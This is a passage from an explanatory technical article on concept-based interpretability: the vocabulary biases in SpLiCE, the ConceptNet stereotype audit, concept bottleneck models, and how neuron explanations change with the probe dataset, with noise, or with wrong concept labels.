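Ideally, SpLiCE would find the fewest terms whose weighted sum points in almost the same direction as the image vector. That problem is hard to solve exactly, so the researchers penalise the total weight instead of the number of terms:

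minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every weight in w at least 0

Here z is the image vector, each column of C is CLIP's vector for one vocabulary term, and w lists the weights. The left-hand part of the formula grows as the weighted sum of the term vectors moves away from the image vector. The right-hand part adds up the weights, and a larger λ pushes more of them to zero. The researchers choose λ so that about 5 to 20 terms keep nonzero weights. They rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

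CLIP's image vectors and text vectors also occupy separate regions of the shared space. To correct for this, the researchers subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average term vector from each term vector, then rescale the results to length 1.

If the vocabulary has only one term, the best weight is the term's similarity to the image minus λ, or zero when the similarity is below λ. With λ at 0.25, "surfer" gets a weight of 0.05 if its similarity is 0.30, and "tuxedo" gets zero if its similarity is 0.10. So the weight SpLiCE gives "surfer" measures how close CLIP has put the word to the image, not whether there is a surfer in the picture.

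### What is on SpLiCE's list?

The vocabulary comes from the captions of LAION-400M. Bhalla and colleagues wanted a list that covered whatever CLIP could have learned, with as little influence as possible from human experts or language models. They removed unsafe samples, then dropped any term whose vector nearly matched another term's and any word pair whose vector nearly matched the average of its two words' vectors. They kept the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent pairs from what remained.

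They do not name the filter that removed the unsafe samples. If it relied on LAION's own safety labels, it would have let hateful captions through, because those labels don't take the text into account.

The frequency cut probably removed more slurs than the filter did. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency in a large collection of text is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank. If LAION-400M's 414 million captions average ten words each, the 10,000th most common word would occur something like 30,000 times. At the rate found in the LAION audit, the hate-speech classifier would flag about 1.2 million of the captions. A slur that occurred only in those would need to be in about one in 40 of them to make the list. This very rough estimate suggests that most slurs are too rare, but that sexual terms repeated across many captions from pornographic sites could easily be common enough. A pair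 that joins a word such as "Latina" to a sexual word could also qualify.

The paper's printed results show some of what got through. Decomposing the average image vector produced "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". Other results include "blackandwhite bw" and "benefit", a cosmetics brand. None of these is offensive, but they are plainly leftovers from web pages.

Bhalla and colleagues do not report checking the finished list for offensive terms, and nobody else seems to have published an audit of it. A person could read all 15,000 terms in a little over eight hours, at two seconds each.

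The researchers acknowledge that LAION "has its own biases" and that the vocabulary may miss important concepts that CLIP encodes. (They name LAION-5B there but LAION-400M when describing their method. The caveat applies either way, because Schuhmann (2022) describes LAION-400M as a previously released subset of LAION-5B.) They found such a gap with ImageNet, where many classes are animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, whose names do not fit into one or two common words. Accuracy rose significantly once they added the class names to the vocabulary. The vocabulary would also miss a garment or ceremony that English captions seldom mention.

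Using a cleaner source might reduce performance very little. The researchers built a second vocabulary in the same way from the captions of MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs that people described for research. On CIFAR-100, the 10,000-word versions of the two vocabularies performed almost identically in classification and in how closely they rebuilt CLIP's vectors. This also means that neither score would reveal an offensive term. The researchers did not report whether the two vocabularies led to different descriptions of people.

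### Women and swimwear in CIFAR-100

SpLiCE can also summarise a whole collection of pictures by decomposing each one and averaging the weights. Bhalla and colleagues did this for the classes "woman" and "man" in CIFAR-100. "Bra" and "swimwear" were among the ten strongest concepts for "woman". For "man", the only items of clothing among the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The researchers then looked at the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

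They conclude that SpLiCE revealed a stereotype in a popular dataset. The inspection supports this, since about 12% is a lot for a class meant to show women in general, but it doesn't settle how much of the result came from the pictures. The researchers give no matching count for men, so a reader can't tell whether the class "man" has few pictures of swimming trunks or whether CLIP connects men with swimwear less readily. CLIP may also associate "swimwear" with pictures of fully dressed women, which would raise the word's rank regardless of how many CIFAR-100 pictures show swimwear. The pictures are tiny, which may make the result depend more on CLIP's learned associations.

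Human labels could separate these possibilities. Annotators who had not seen SpLiCE's output would mark every picture of a man or woman that shows swimwear or underwear. Suppose they marked 70 pictures of women and 20 of men. If SpLiCE gave the swimwear concepts to nearly all of those 90 pictures and hardly any others, it would have described the dataset correctly. If it also gave them to 50 pictures of women in other clothes and to none of men in other clothes, those 50 errors would come from CLIP.

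The paper includes a similar test with birds. Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Its training set shows most landbirds on land and most waterbirds on water, while its test set is mostly balanced. In the training set, SpLiCE's average weight for "bamboo" was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test set, the two were nearly equal, at 0.010 and 0.008. Most of the training gap must have come from the data, because a gap caused by CLIP associating landbirds with bamboo should have remained when the backgrounds changed. SpLiCE's weights also closely followed the true shares of yellow cars and convertibles in a collection of cars from 1991 to 2012.

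These results are encouraging for objects and backgrounds, but pictures of people may be harder. For ImageNet's "kimono" class, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. The captions needn't have been demeaning, since shops sell many dolls in kimonos and accurate captions of those dolls would create the same link.

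"Doll" may be correct and worth knowing as a statement about CLIP, because it suggests that CLIP places people in kimonos near dolls, but it is false as a statement about ImageNet's pictures, and that error comes from the tool's data. The same applies to any "swimwear" that CLIP adds to pictures of dressed women. Someone who uses SpLiCE to audit a dataset therefore has to look at the pictures as well.

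Even as a description of CLIP, the words are approximate. SpLiCE's vocabulary often rebuilt CLIP's vectors no more closely than a list of random vectors did, although it did much better in classification. The researchers think the missing part has no meaning that words could express. *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)* (Li, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found that some useful information is lost too. In a search for MSCOCO pictures with the same content as a query picture, using one version of CLIP, average precision over the top 20 results was 0.791 for the original vectors and 0.737 for vectors rebuilt from SpLiCE's words.

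Deleting "doll" from the list might not help either, because a similar term can take its place. The association is in CLIP's vectors, and the list only determines which word expresses it. Suppose the picture's similarity is 0.30 to "doll" and 0.28 to "figurine", and the two terms have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. With λ at 0.25, "doll" gets a weight of 0.05. That accounts for 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 of the similarity to "figurine", which leaves 0.24, just too little for "figurine" to get a weight. If a developer deletes "doll", the full 0.28 counts and "figurine" gets a weight of 0.03.

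A developer could instead try to change CLIP, for example with the procedure Gentile (2026) describes for pruning unsafe concepts from its weights. This makes sense when CLIP is only a tool for explaining another model. But if CLIP is the model being studied, the pruned version is a different model, and an explanation of it could hide a fault in the original.

### What the ConceptNet audit found

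ConceptNet stores everyday knowledge as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "dog, IsA, animal". Much of it comes from a project that collected common-sense statements from volunteers online, and other parts come from expert sources such as WordNet.

In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) checked what ConceptNet contains about 329 words for people and groups, sorted into origin, gender, religion and profession. They extracted more than 100,000 triples, turned each into a sentence, and hid the group's name so that it could not affect the scores. Two classifiers then scored the sentences, one for sentiment (whether the wording is positive or negative) and one for regard (whether the sentence makes the group look good or bad).

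In ConceptNet, 4.5% of the statements were polarised in sentiment and 3.4% in regard. Both figures include praise as well as insults, because the researchers also object to blanket statements such as "British people are brilliant". The shares were 36.5% and 38.6% in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements taken from websites. The shares also differed widely between groups. For some words, up to 17% of ConceptNet's statements had negative regard, and up to 30% had positive sentiment.

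However, the classifiers make many mistakes. Crowd workers labelled 3,000 ConceptNet statements and found prejudice in only 34% of the statements the regard classifier flagged and 53% of those the sentiment classifier flagged. The sentiment classifier also missed about three quarters of the statements the workers considered prejudiced. The workers often disagreed with one another too.

The audit shows that ConceptNet contains prejudice, such as "lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest", but how much is much less certain. Some of the flagged phrases don't seem to be stereotypes. Those for "British" include "accident and emergency" and "blind man's buff", which look like dictionary notes on British usage rather than claims about the British. Those for "female" include "weaker sex", which is a stereotype, but also "cervical cancer".

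Mehrabi and colleagues also tested COMeT, a small language model that other researchers had trained on ConceptNet to produce new triples. They prompted it with every pairing of a group word and one of 34 relations, and kept the ten best completions for each, about 112,000 statements. These included "muslim, Causes, terrorism" and "mexican, Causes, poverty". Mehrabi and colleagues then removed every polarised triple, positive or negative, from the training data and retrained the model.

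| Share of COMeT's statements | Original | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral by sentiment | 62.6% | 63.2% |
| Neutral by regard | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| Neutral according to people | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Valid common sense according to people | 55.8% | 49.9% |

Filtering helped a little but made the statements less accurate. The share of valid statements fell from 41.0% to 30.1% for words about origin and hardly changed for professions.

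The small improvement suggests that ConceptNet's polarised triples were not the main cause of the problem. On average, about 95% of ConceptNet's statements about a group were neutral in sentiment, a far higher share than in COMeT's output even before filtering. Some of the difference may come from the text the underlying language model was trained on before ConceptNet, and some from the test, which prompts COMeT for what every group "causes" whether or not there is a sensible answer. Filtering also left in any prejudice that the classifiers failed to detect.

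### Which ConceptNet entries reach a bottleneck model?

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model turns a finished network into one that reasons through named concepts. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) first obtain a vector for each concept. They either train it on labelled pictures, as TCAV does, or take CLIP's text vector for the concept's name. The collection of vectors is the concept bank. For an input with activations f(x), the score of concept i is

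⟨f(x), cᵢ⟩ ÷ ‖cᵢ‖²

where cᵢ is the concept's vector. A simple linear classifier then predicts the answer from the scores, and its weights serve as the explanation. In the published example, the class "rose" relies on "flower", "thorns" and "red".

For the version that uses CLIP's text vectors, the researchers look up each class name in ConceptNet and keep every term linked to it by one of five relations: hasA, isA, partOf, HasProperty and MadeOf. This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10, 527 for CIFAR-100 and 822 for COCO-Stuff, a labelled version of MSCOCO. The method is attractive because it needs no labelled pictures and works better than using labelled concepts. On CIFAR-100 it reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 52.0% using 170 labelled concepts from Broden. The original network reached 70.1%.

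The restriction to five relations keeps out much of what the audit found. None of the prejudiced ConceptNet triples that Mehrabi and colleagues print, such as "church, UsedFor, brain washing" and "politician, CapableOf, tell lies", would pass, because they use UsedFor, RelatedTo, CapableOf and AtLocation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose the five relations to get the parts, properties and broader categories of objects, and do not present the restriction as a safeguard. Triples with these relations seldom contain opinions.

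HasProperty and isA could still admit stereotypes, because either can attach a judgement to a group. COMeT, a model that learned its relations from ConceptNet, generated "economist, HasProperty, sexist" and an isA statement that applies a sexual slur to "ladies". These statements may have no matching entries in ConceptNet, but any entry of the same form would enter the concept bank.

It would also have to concern one of the classes. CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, so the risk there is small. CIFAR-100 has the classes "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", all of which are among the audit's 329 words. Neither paper lists the isA and HasProperty entries for them. Looking these up would take a few minutes, and a developer who wanted a bottleneck model to recognise occupations should do so for words such as "nurse" and "lawyer".

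Any class can use any concept in the bank. The COCO-Stuff model recognised "handbag" mainly through "bag", "platform", "woman", "person" and "toiletry". Earlier research had shown that handbags in this dataset usually appear with people, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues take concept lists like this one as evidence that their model reveals biases in its training data. This is convincing for "person". "Woman" may have a high weight because women carry most of the handbags in the pictures, or because CLIP places the word "woman" close to pictures of handbags even when nobody is in them. Photographs of handbags on their own would help to distinguish these two explanations.

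A developer who distrusts a concept can set its weight to zero. In a study with 30 volunteers, this raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. Most volunteers needed only their own judgement of ten listed concepts. The study covered faults caused by misleading objects, such as a cat beside every keyboard, but not stereotypes about people.

### Lists from language models and word counts

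Other developers ask a large language model which concepts would help recognise each class. Bhalla and colleagues object that such lists suit only one task and are subject to the language model's biases. When they replaced SpLiCE's vocabulary with one written by a language model, classification and reconstruction both became significantly worse. These scores do not measure stereotypes, and vocabulary size may explain part of the decline, since their own 5,000-word vocabularies also classified less well than their 10,000-word ones.

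In a user study, people found SpLiCE's explanations more informative and more relevant to the picture than those of two methods whose vocabularies came from language models. This doesn't show that SpLiCE's explanations were less stereotyped, because a rater may well find a stereotype relevant. COMeT is more direct evidence that a language model can produce a prejudiced list. But it is a small model from 2019 that wasn't trained to avoid offence, so its results are weak evidence of what a current model would write.

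Even a list of common English words, such as CLIP-Dissect's, reflects what people write on the web, though unlike captions, that writing isn't linked to pictures. According to the tool's code repository, Oikarinen and Weng took their lists of 10,000 and 20,000 words from the public project google-10000-english. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, traces the words to counts that Google published. Google Research's *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* explains that those counts came from a trillion words of public web pages.

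The project offers separate versions without swear words, so the standard list contains some. The CLIP-Dissect repository links to the project but doesn't specify which version its list came from. A neuron that responds to nudity could therefore get an obscene name, though the name might be accurate.

The list is also used outside CLIP-Dissect. A model page on AlphaNeural shows that MSAE, a newer sparse autoencoder for CLIP, takes the names for its latents from a file called "clip_disect_20k". CLIP-Dissect users can switch to another list with a command-line option. A version without swear words would prevent obscene names, but it would still contain "woman", "nurse" and "doll", and CLIP would still determine which pictures those words match.

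## Does the same model get a different explanation when the probe dataset changes?

A neuron's behaviour is fixed once training ends, so a reliable tool should describe it in much the same way whichever suitable pictures it uses. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct description by explaining one model twice, with two probe datasets, and comparing the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with three explanation methods, and each gave very different results when the probe dataset changed.

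### One scene classifier, two photo collections

The model was ResNet18, an image network trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" and "corn field". The researchers explained the model once with ADE20K, which has 19,733 pictures, and once with Pascal, which has 10,103. Both datasets are included in Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

Their simplest method predicts the classifier's answer from the concept labels alone, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" when the probe dataset was ADE20K, but "plaything" and "road" when it was Pascal. The Pascal explanation of "conference room" relied on napkins, plates and candles, and the one for "corn field" included "dog".

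The researchers then ran Network Dissection, which names each neuron after the concept whose labelled pixels best match its active pixels. In the network's second-to-last layer, 123 neurons got a label with both datasets. These are some of them, with their IoU scores:

| Neuron | Label with ADE20K | Label with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
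| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |

The paper's main text reports 60 of the 123 pairs as very different, but 69 are marked that way in its appendix, which lists every pair. Some pairs are a matter of judgement. In the appendix, "car" and "bus" are marked as radically different, but "computer" and "TV monitor" are marked as similar. On either count, about half of the 123 neurons got conflicting names. The other 389 of the layer's 512 neurons missed the cut-off of 0.04 with at least one dataset, so the comparison leaves out every neuron that got a name from only one dataset.

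The problem is hard to detect from the scores. The explanation "pool table" for neuron 446 scored almost five times the cut-off, so someone who had used only ADE20K would have had no reason to doubt it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how many labels change between two random halves of the same dataset, so some of the disagreement could come from sampling variation.

### Why can two vectors for one concept differ?

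The third method was TCAV, which represents a concept as a vector in the network's activation space. The researchers trained one vector on ADE20K and another on Pascal for each of 32 common concepts, then compared the two by cosine similarity:

cos θ = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle θ between vectors a and b. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average over the 32 concepts was about 0.08, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 85 degrees. Two random vectors with 512 entries typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the paired vectors were on average slightly more similar than random ones. Similarity was highest for "ceiling" (0.267) and lowest for "rock" (−0.024).

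Yet each vector detected its concept well. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) averaged 92.0% for ADE20K and 88.1% for Pascal. AUC is the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random picture without it, so guessing gives 50%.

Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both detect the same concept because a concept usually affects the activations in more than one way. Suppose one activation rises when a picture shows thin wooden legs and another rises when it shows a cushion. A classifier trained on pictures of dining rooms could detect chairs by their legs, giving the vector (1, 0), while one trained on pictures of lounges could detect them by their cushions, giving (0, 1). Each vector detects chairs in its own collection, but the cosine between them is 0. A TCAV test measures whether moving along the vector raises a class's score, so the two vectors could lead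 to different conclusions about whether the network relies on "chair".

That last step is an inference, since Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors, not the TCAV scores. Cosine similarity can also exaggerate the disagreement between vectors. When several activations carry the same information, a classifier can divide its weight among them in many ways, so even vectors from two halves of ADE20K might have a cosine well below 1. The conflicting neuron names are therefore stronger evidence than the vectors.

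### What differs between ADE20K and Pascal

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the two datasets show different things. They compare base rates, the share of pictures that contain a given concept. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures (about 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20K's (about 100). They trained on 60% of each dataset, which left around 60 dog pictures from ADE20K. With so few, "dog" could hardly become important to the explanation of any scene. With Pascal, it could become important to the explanation of "corn field" if the classifier tended to give that answer for pictures of dogs on grass.

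But base rates cannot be the whole cause. Chairs are about equally common in both datasets, at 16.7% in ADE20K and 13.5% in Pascal, yet the two "chair" vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.034. The pictures also differ in composition. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little of the room, while ADE20K's show whole bedrooms.

The researchers also estimated how much of the classifier's behaviour each dataset could capture. They replaced the classifier's last layer with a new one trained to reproduce the original's answers on the probe pictures. The new layer could use everything the rest of the network computed, so an explanation limited to concept labels should do no better. It matched 75.7% of the original answers using ADE20K and 63.7% using Pascal. A similar test on a bird classifier, using pictures from the dataset it was trained on, gave 89.3%.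 Part of the shortfall may come from the datasets' size, since the training share of Pascal has only about 17 pictures for each of the 365 scenes.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data, though they concede that few large datasets have concept labels. This advice suits someone who wants to know how a model handles ordinary inputs, but it may not suit an overseer worried about unusual ones. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post by testingthewaters (2026), points out that people want interpretability partly because models behave unexpectedly on inputs outside their training data. A probe dataset that closely matched the training data would contain few such inputs.

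### Could both labels be right?

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, such as pool tables and horses. If neuron 239 is polysemantic, neither label is false, because each dataset revealed a real part of its behaviour.

Ramaswamy and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that if a neuron responded to both concepts, both should score above 0.04 on the same dataset. They checked both labels on both datasets for all 69 neurons with conflicting names, and found only seven for which both labels passed that threshold on the same dataset. For neuron 239, neither label passed on the other dataset, with "horse" scoring 0.011 on ADE20K and "pool table" scoring 0.0 on Pascal.

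This doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons, because a concept cannot score well in a collection that contains very little of it. Suppose a neuron is active on 0.5% of ADE20K's pixels, including every horse pixel, but horses cover only 0.01% of the pixels. The IoU is then 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, below the cut-off. A neuron that responded strongly to both horses and pool tables would produce the same pattern as neuron 239 if ADE20K had few horses and Pascal had few pool tables.

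The two collections also use different words for the same objects: Pascal's "bus", "train" and "airplane" are "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane" in ADE20K. Eighteen of the 69 neurons had one of these three Pascal labels, and all 18 scored exactly 0.0 for it on ADE20K, apparently because ADE20K's pictures are not labeled with that word. For example, neuron 309 was labeled "bus" with Pascal and "washer" with ADE20K, where "washer" scored 0.109. "Autobus" could have scored anything up to 0.109, but the table lists only the 0.0 for "bus". A fairer test would merge the two collections, use one name for each object and include similar numbers of horses and pool tables.

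Research from 2026 suggests that polysemantic neurons are rarer than many people assumed, although most of it concerns language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as one thing. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in a related model have either a single role or one that clearly dominates, but that some are genuinely polysemantic.

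*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once to a language model's output in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in the paper adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A tool that labels neurons only by what activates them might call this a security neuron when run on one corpus and a religious neuron when run on another, missing both times that it adds "John".

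Cammarata re-examined a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars in an early image network, and now thinks it detects a V shape they share (*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, 2026). Neuron 239 might likewise detect a shape shared by horses and pool tables, in which case both of its labels are wrong. The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

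None of these estimates carries over to the scene classifier, because the share of easily interpreted neurons varies greatly with a network's design. Cammarata also reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original early image network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in an improved version. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for the ResNet18 used in the dataset swap.

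The objection changes the diagnosis of the problem more than its practical effect. If both labels are right, each is still incomplete, so someone who has read only "pool table" will not expect the neuron to respond to a horse.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the scene

An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and shower" assumes that the network can detect toilets and showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the activations of a ResNet18. They compared how well those classifiers detected their concepts with how well the scene classifier recognised scenes.

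The measure was normalised average precision. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that contain the concept, and average precision combines the precision values obtained as the detector's threshold is lowered to find more of those pictures. Rare concepts would otherwise score worse just for being rare, so the normalised version treats every concept as if it appeared in one picture out of 365. High scores are hard to get at that rate. For example, if 1,000 out of 365,000 pictures show beds, a detector that finds 80% of the beds and wrongly flags 1% of the other pictures will flag 800 pictures with beds and 3,640 without, so its precision is only 18%.

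The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photographs often used with concept bottleneck models, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. Guessing would give about 0.3% to 0.5%, so most of the concept detectors did better than chance, but they were far less reliable than the classifiers they were meant to explain.

The researchers also checked whether explanations use the concepts that are easier to detect. They took ten random scene classes and the five most important concepts for each, according to a tool called Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the class itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door". For "water park", though, three of the five concepts were easier to detect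 than the class.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. If a network can barely detect screen doors, it probably doesn't identify bathrooms by finding screen doors first. Screen doors may appear in the explanation only because the probe dataset has a label for them and they often occur in the same pictures as something the network does use.

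Low scores are a reason to distrust an explanation, but they don't prove that the network ignores the concept. A network could combine weak evidence for a toilet, a bath and tiles into a confident scene prediction, and each concept would then be harder to detect than the scene. Scenes also had an advantage in the comparison, because all the scene classifier's layers were trained on Places365, while each concept classifier was a single linear layer on top of a network trained for something else, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. However, using activations from a network trained on Places365 made no significant difference.

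### One neuron, three meanings in text

The same problem occurs with text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early Google language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that produced its highest values.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 changed with the dataset. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates, such as a bomber being rammed in September 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each group looked like good evidence for a different explanation, although the model was the same.

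The researchers then tested how common this was, using 624,712 sentences from four corpora. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were a neuron's top sentences or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

They also tried random directions, which mix all 768 numbers in arbitrary proportions. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of those 33 sets, about the same share as for neurons. A clear pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a meaning.

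Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest in any direction are often neighbours with a shared topic. Each corpus also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell the four apart with high accuracy. So the furthest sentences in a given direction are about one topic in Quora and another in the novels. The illusion also came partly from the annotators, some of whom found patterns much more readily than others.

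Some directions in BERT do keep a stable meaning across corpora, but most of the relationships visible in one corpus are absent from at least one of the others. The researchers sorted each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four. That is still far more than expected by chance, which would produce a trend in 1.7% of pairs in one corpus and almost none in all four.

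These results do not contradict the 2026 findings on language models. Cammarata, Tigges and their colleagues studied units inside a model's layers, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues studied the numbers in BERT's final output, and their sample was small.

Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test every explanation on several datasets. Researchers can do some of this in one run by using a mixed corpus. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, and the top texts for each neuron came from at least two of its component collections, which makes a pattern shared by those texts more convincing. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

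### What random noise does to neuron names

Changing the probe images too slightly to see can even change the names given to neurons. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) explained another scene classifier, VGG16, before and after adding random noise to every probe image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, or about 5 steps on the usual 255-step scale.

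They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, a tool that learned from MILANNOTATIONS to write a short description of each neuron. These are the shares of neurons in the last convolutional layer whose explanation changed:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Network Dissection | MILAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 18.4% |
| 0.02 | 6.1% | 28.7% |
| 0.05 | 17.6% | 41.8% |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 28%" applies to MILAN's free-text descriptions. Network Dissection's labels were much more stable, especially in earlier layers. At a noise level of 0.02, about 1% of them changed one block earlier in the network, and none changed in the block before that.

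MILAN's figures depend on how different two descriptions must be to count as changed. Srivastava and colleagues used an automatic similarity score and set the cut-off after judging 500 pairs by hand. Under this rule, "plants" and "green grass" count as different, so some of the changes are small.

Near-ties probably explain many of the changes in Network Dissection's labels. In the dataset swap, it labeled neuron 383 "bed" with ADE20K because "bed" scored 0.069 and "curtain" 0.064. A slight shift in the active pixels could reverse that order. If a tool also printed the runner-up and its score, readers could see which labels are this fragile.

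The noise test gives a rough idea of how much the choice of pictures matters. Invisible noise changed 6% of Network Dissection's labels in VGG16's last convolutional layer, while switching from ADE20K to Pascal changed about half of those in ResNet18's second-to-last layer. The two tests used different networks and pictures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that switching datasets did more than relabel a few units whose top concepts had nearly equal scores.

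Srivastava and colleagues also found that deliberately altering a small share of the probe images can change most of the names given to neurons in a network's deeper layers. An auditor should therefore not rely on a probe dataset supplied by the model's developer.

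## What do wrong concept labels do to models built to be explainable?

A concept bottleneck model learns from concept labels, so errors in them change the model as well as its explanation. The first part of the model scores each concept, and the second part, the label predictor, uses those scores to produce an answer. The scores also serve as the explanation. If the labels for "red belly" are wrong, the model may give a high score for a red belly that isn't there and misidentify the bird as a result. By contrast, when Network Dissection gives a neuron the wrong name, the network itself doesn't change, and someone can explain it again with better data.

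Koh and colleagues proposed these models partly so that people could correct them. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can change that score, and the model recalculates the severity of the arthritis. Wrong concept labels can also interfere with these corrections, because the label predictor learns from them what each concept implies.

### How good are the bird labels?

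Most research on this problem uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes. A single crowd worker, not a bird expert, labelled each photograph. Some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species to try to remove such inconsistencies. They then dropped every attribute that applied to fewer than ten species, leaving the 112 concepts that most later studies use.

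Nobody seems to have measured the true error rate, which would require experts to relabel a sample. The closest figure comes from *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), which compared the voted labels with the workers' original ones. The two agreed about 82% of the time, so they conflicted on about 20 of the 112 concepts for a typical photograph. Agreement rose only to about 84% where the workers were certain.

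Either the voted label or the worker's label can be wrong. A voted label may mark a leg colour as present when the legs are out of view. Voting also removes differences between males and females of a species. Workers made mistakes too, such as describing a bird's tail when only its head was visible.

A model that reported only the features visible in the picture would match the voted labels about 82% of the time, but Koh and colleagues' models matched them about 97% of the time. Models can do this by recognising the species and filling in its typical features. Saralajew and colleagues tested a version that computed each concept score from a small patch of the picture. After training on voted labels, it computed the scores for body, wing and tail concepts from the bird's head. A high score for "grey tail" may then mean only that the bird has the head of a species that usually has a grey tail.

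### Flipping labels on purpose

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of additional wrong labels by flipping each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability, from "present" to "absent" or the reverse. They used CUB and AwA2, which has 85 attributes and 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. In some runs they also corrupted the species labels, but flipping the concept labels alone did almost as much damage.

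| Labels flipped | CUB: species accuracy | CUB: concept accuracy | CUB: wrong concepts per bird | AwA2: animal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 4 | 86.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 7 | 85.5% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 9 | 82.3% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 12 | 77.1% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 16 | 41.9% |

A concept error rate of 3.5% over 112 concepts means about 4 wrong concepts per bird, and a rate of 14.6% means about 16. On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points. Accuracy fell less on AwA2, perhaps because it has about 750 photographs of each animal, compared with about 60 of each bird species in CUB.

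A concept accuracy of 85.4% is less impressive than it sounds because most birds lack most of the concepts. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent labels at about one to nine for an average concept, so a model could be right most of the time by calling every concept absent. Park and colleagues also used a concept alignment score, which measures how well a model's internal representations match the true concepts. When they flipped 40% of the labels on CUB, this score fell from 84.3% to 58.4%.

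### Why a few concepts do most of the damage

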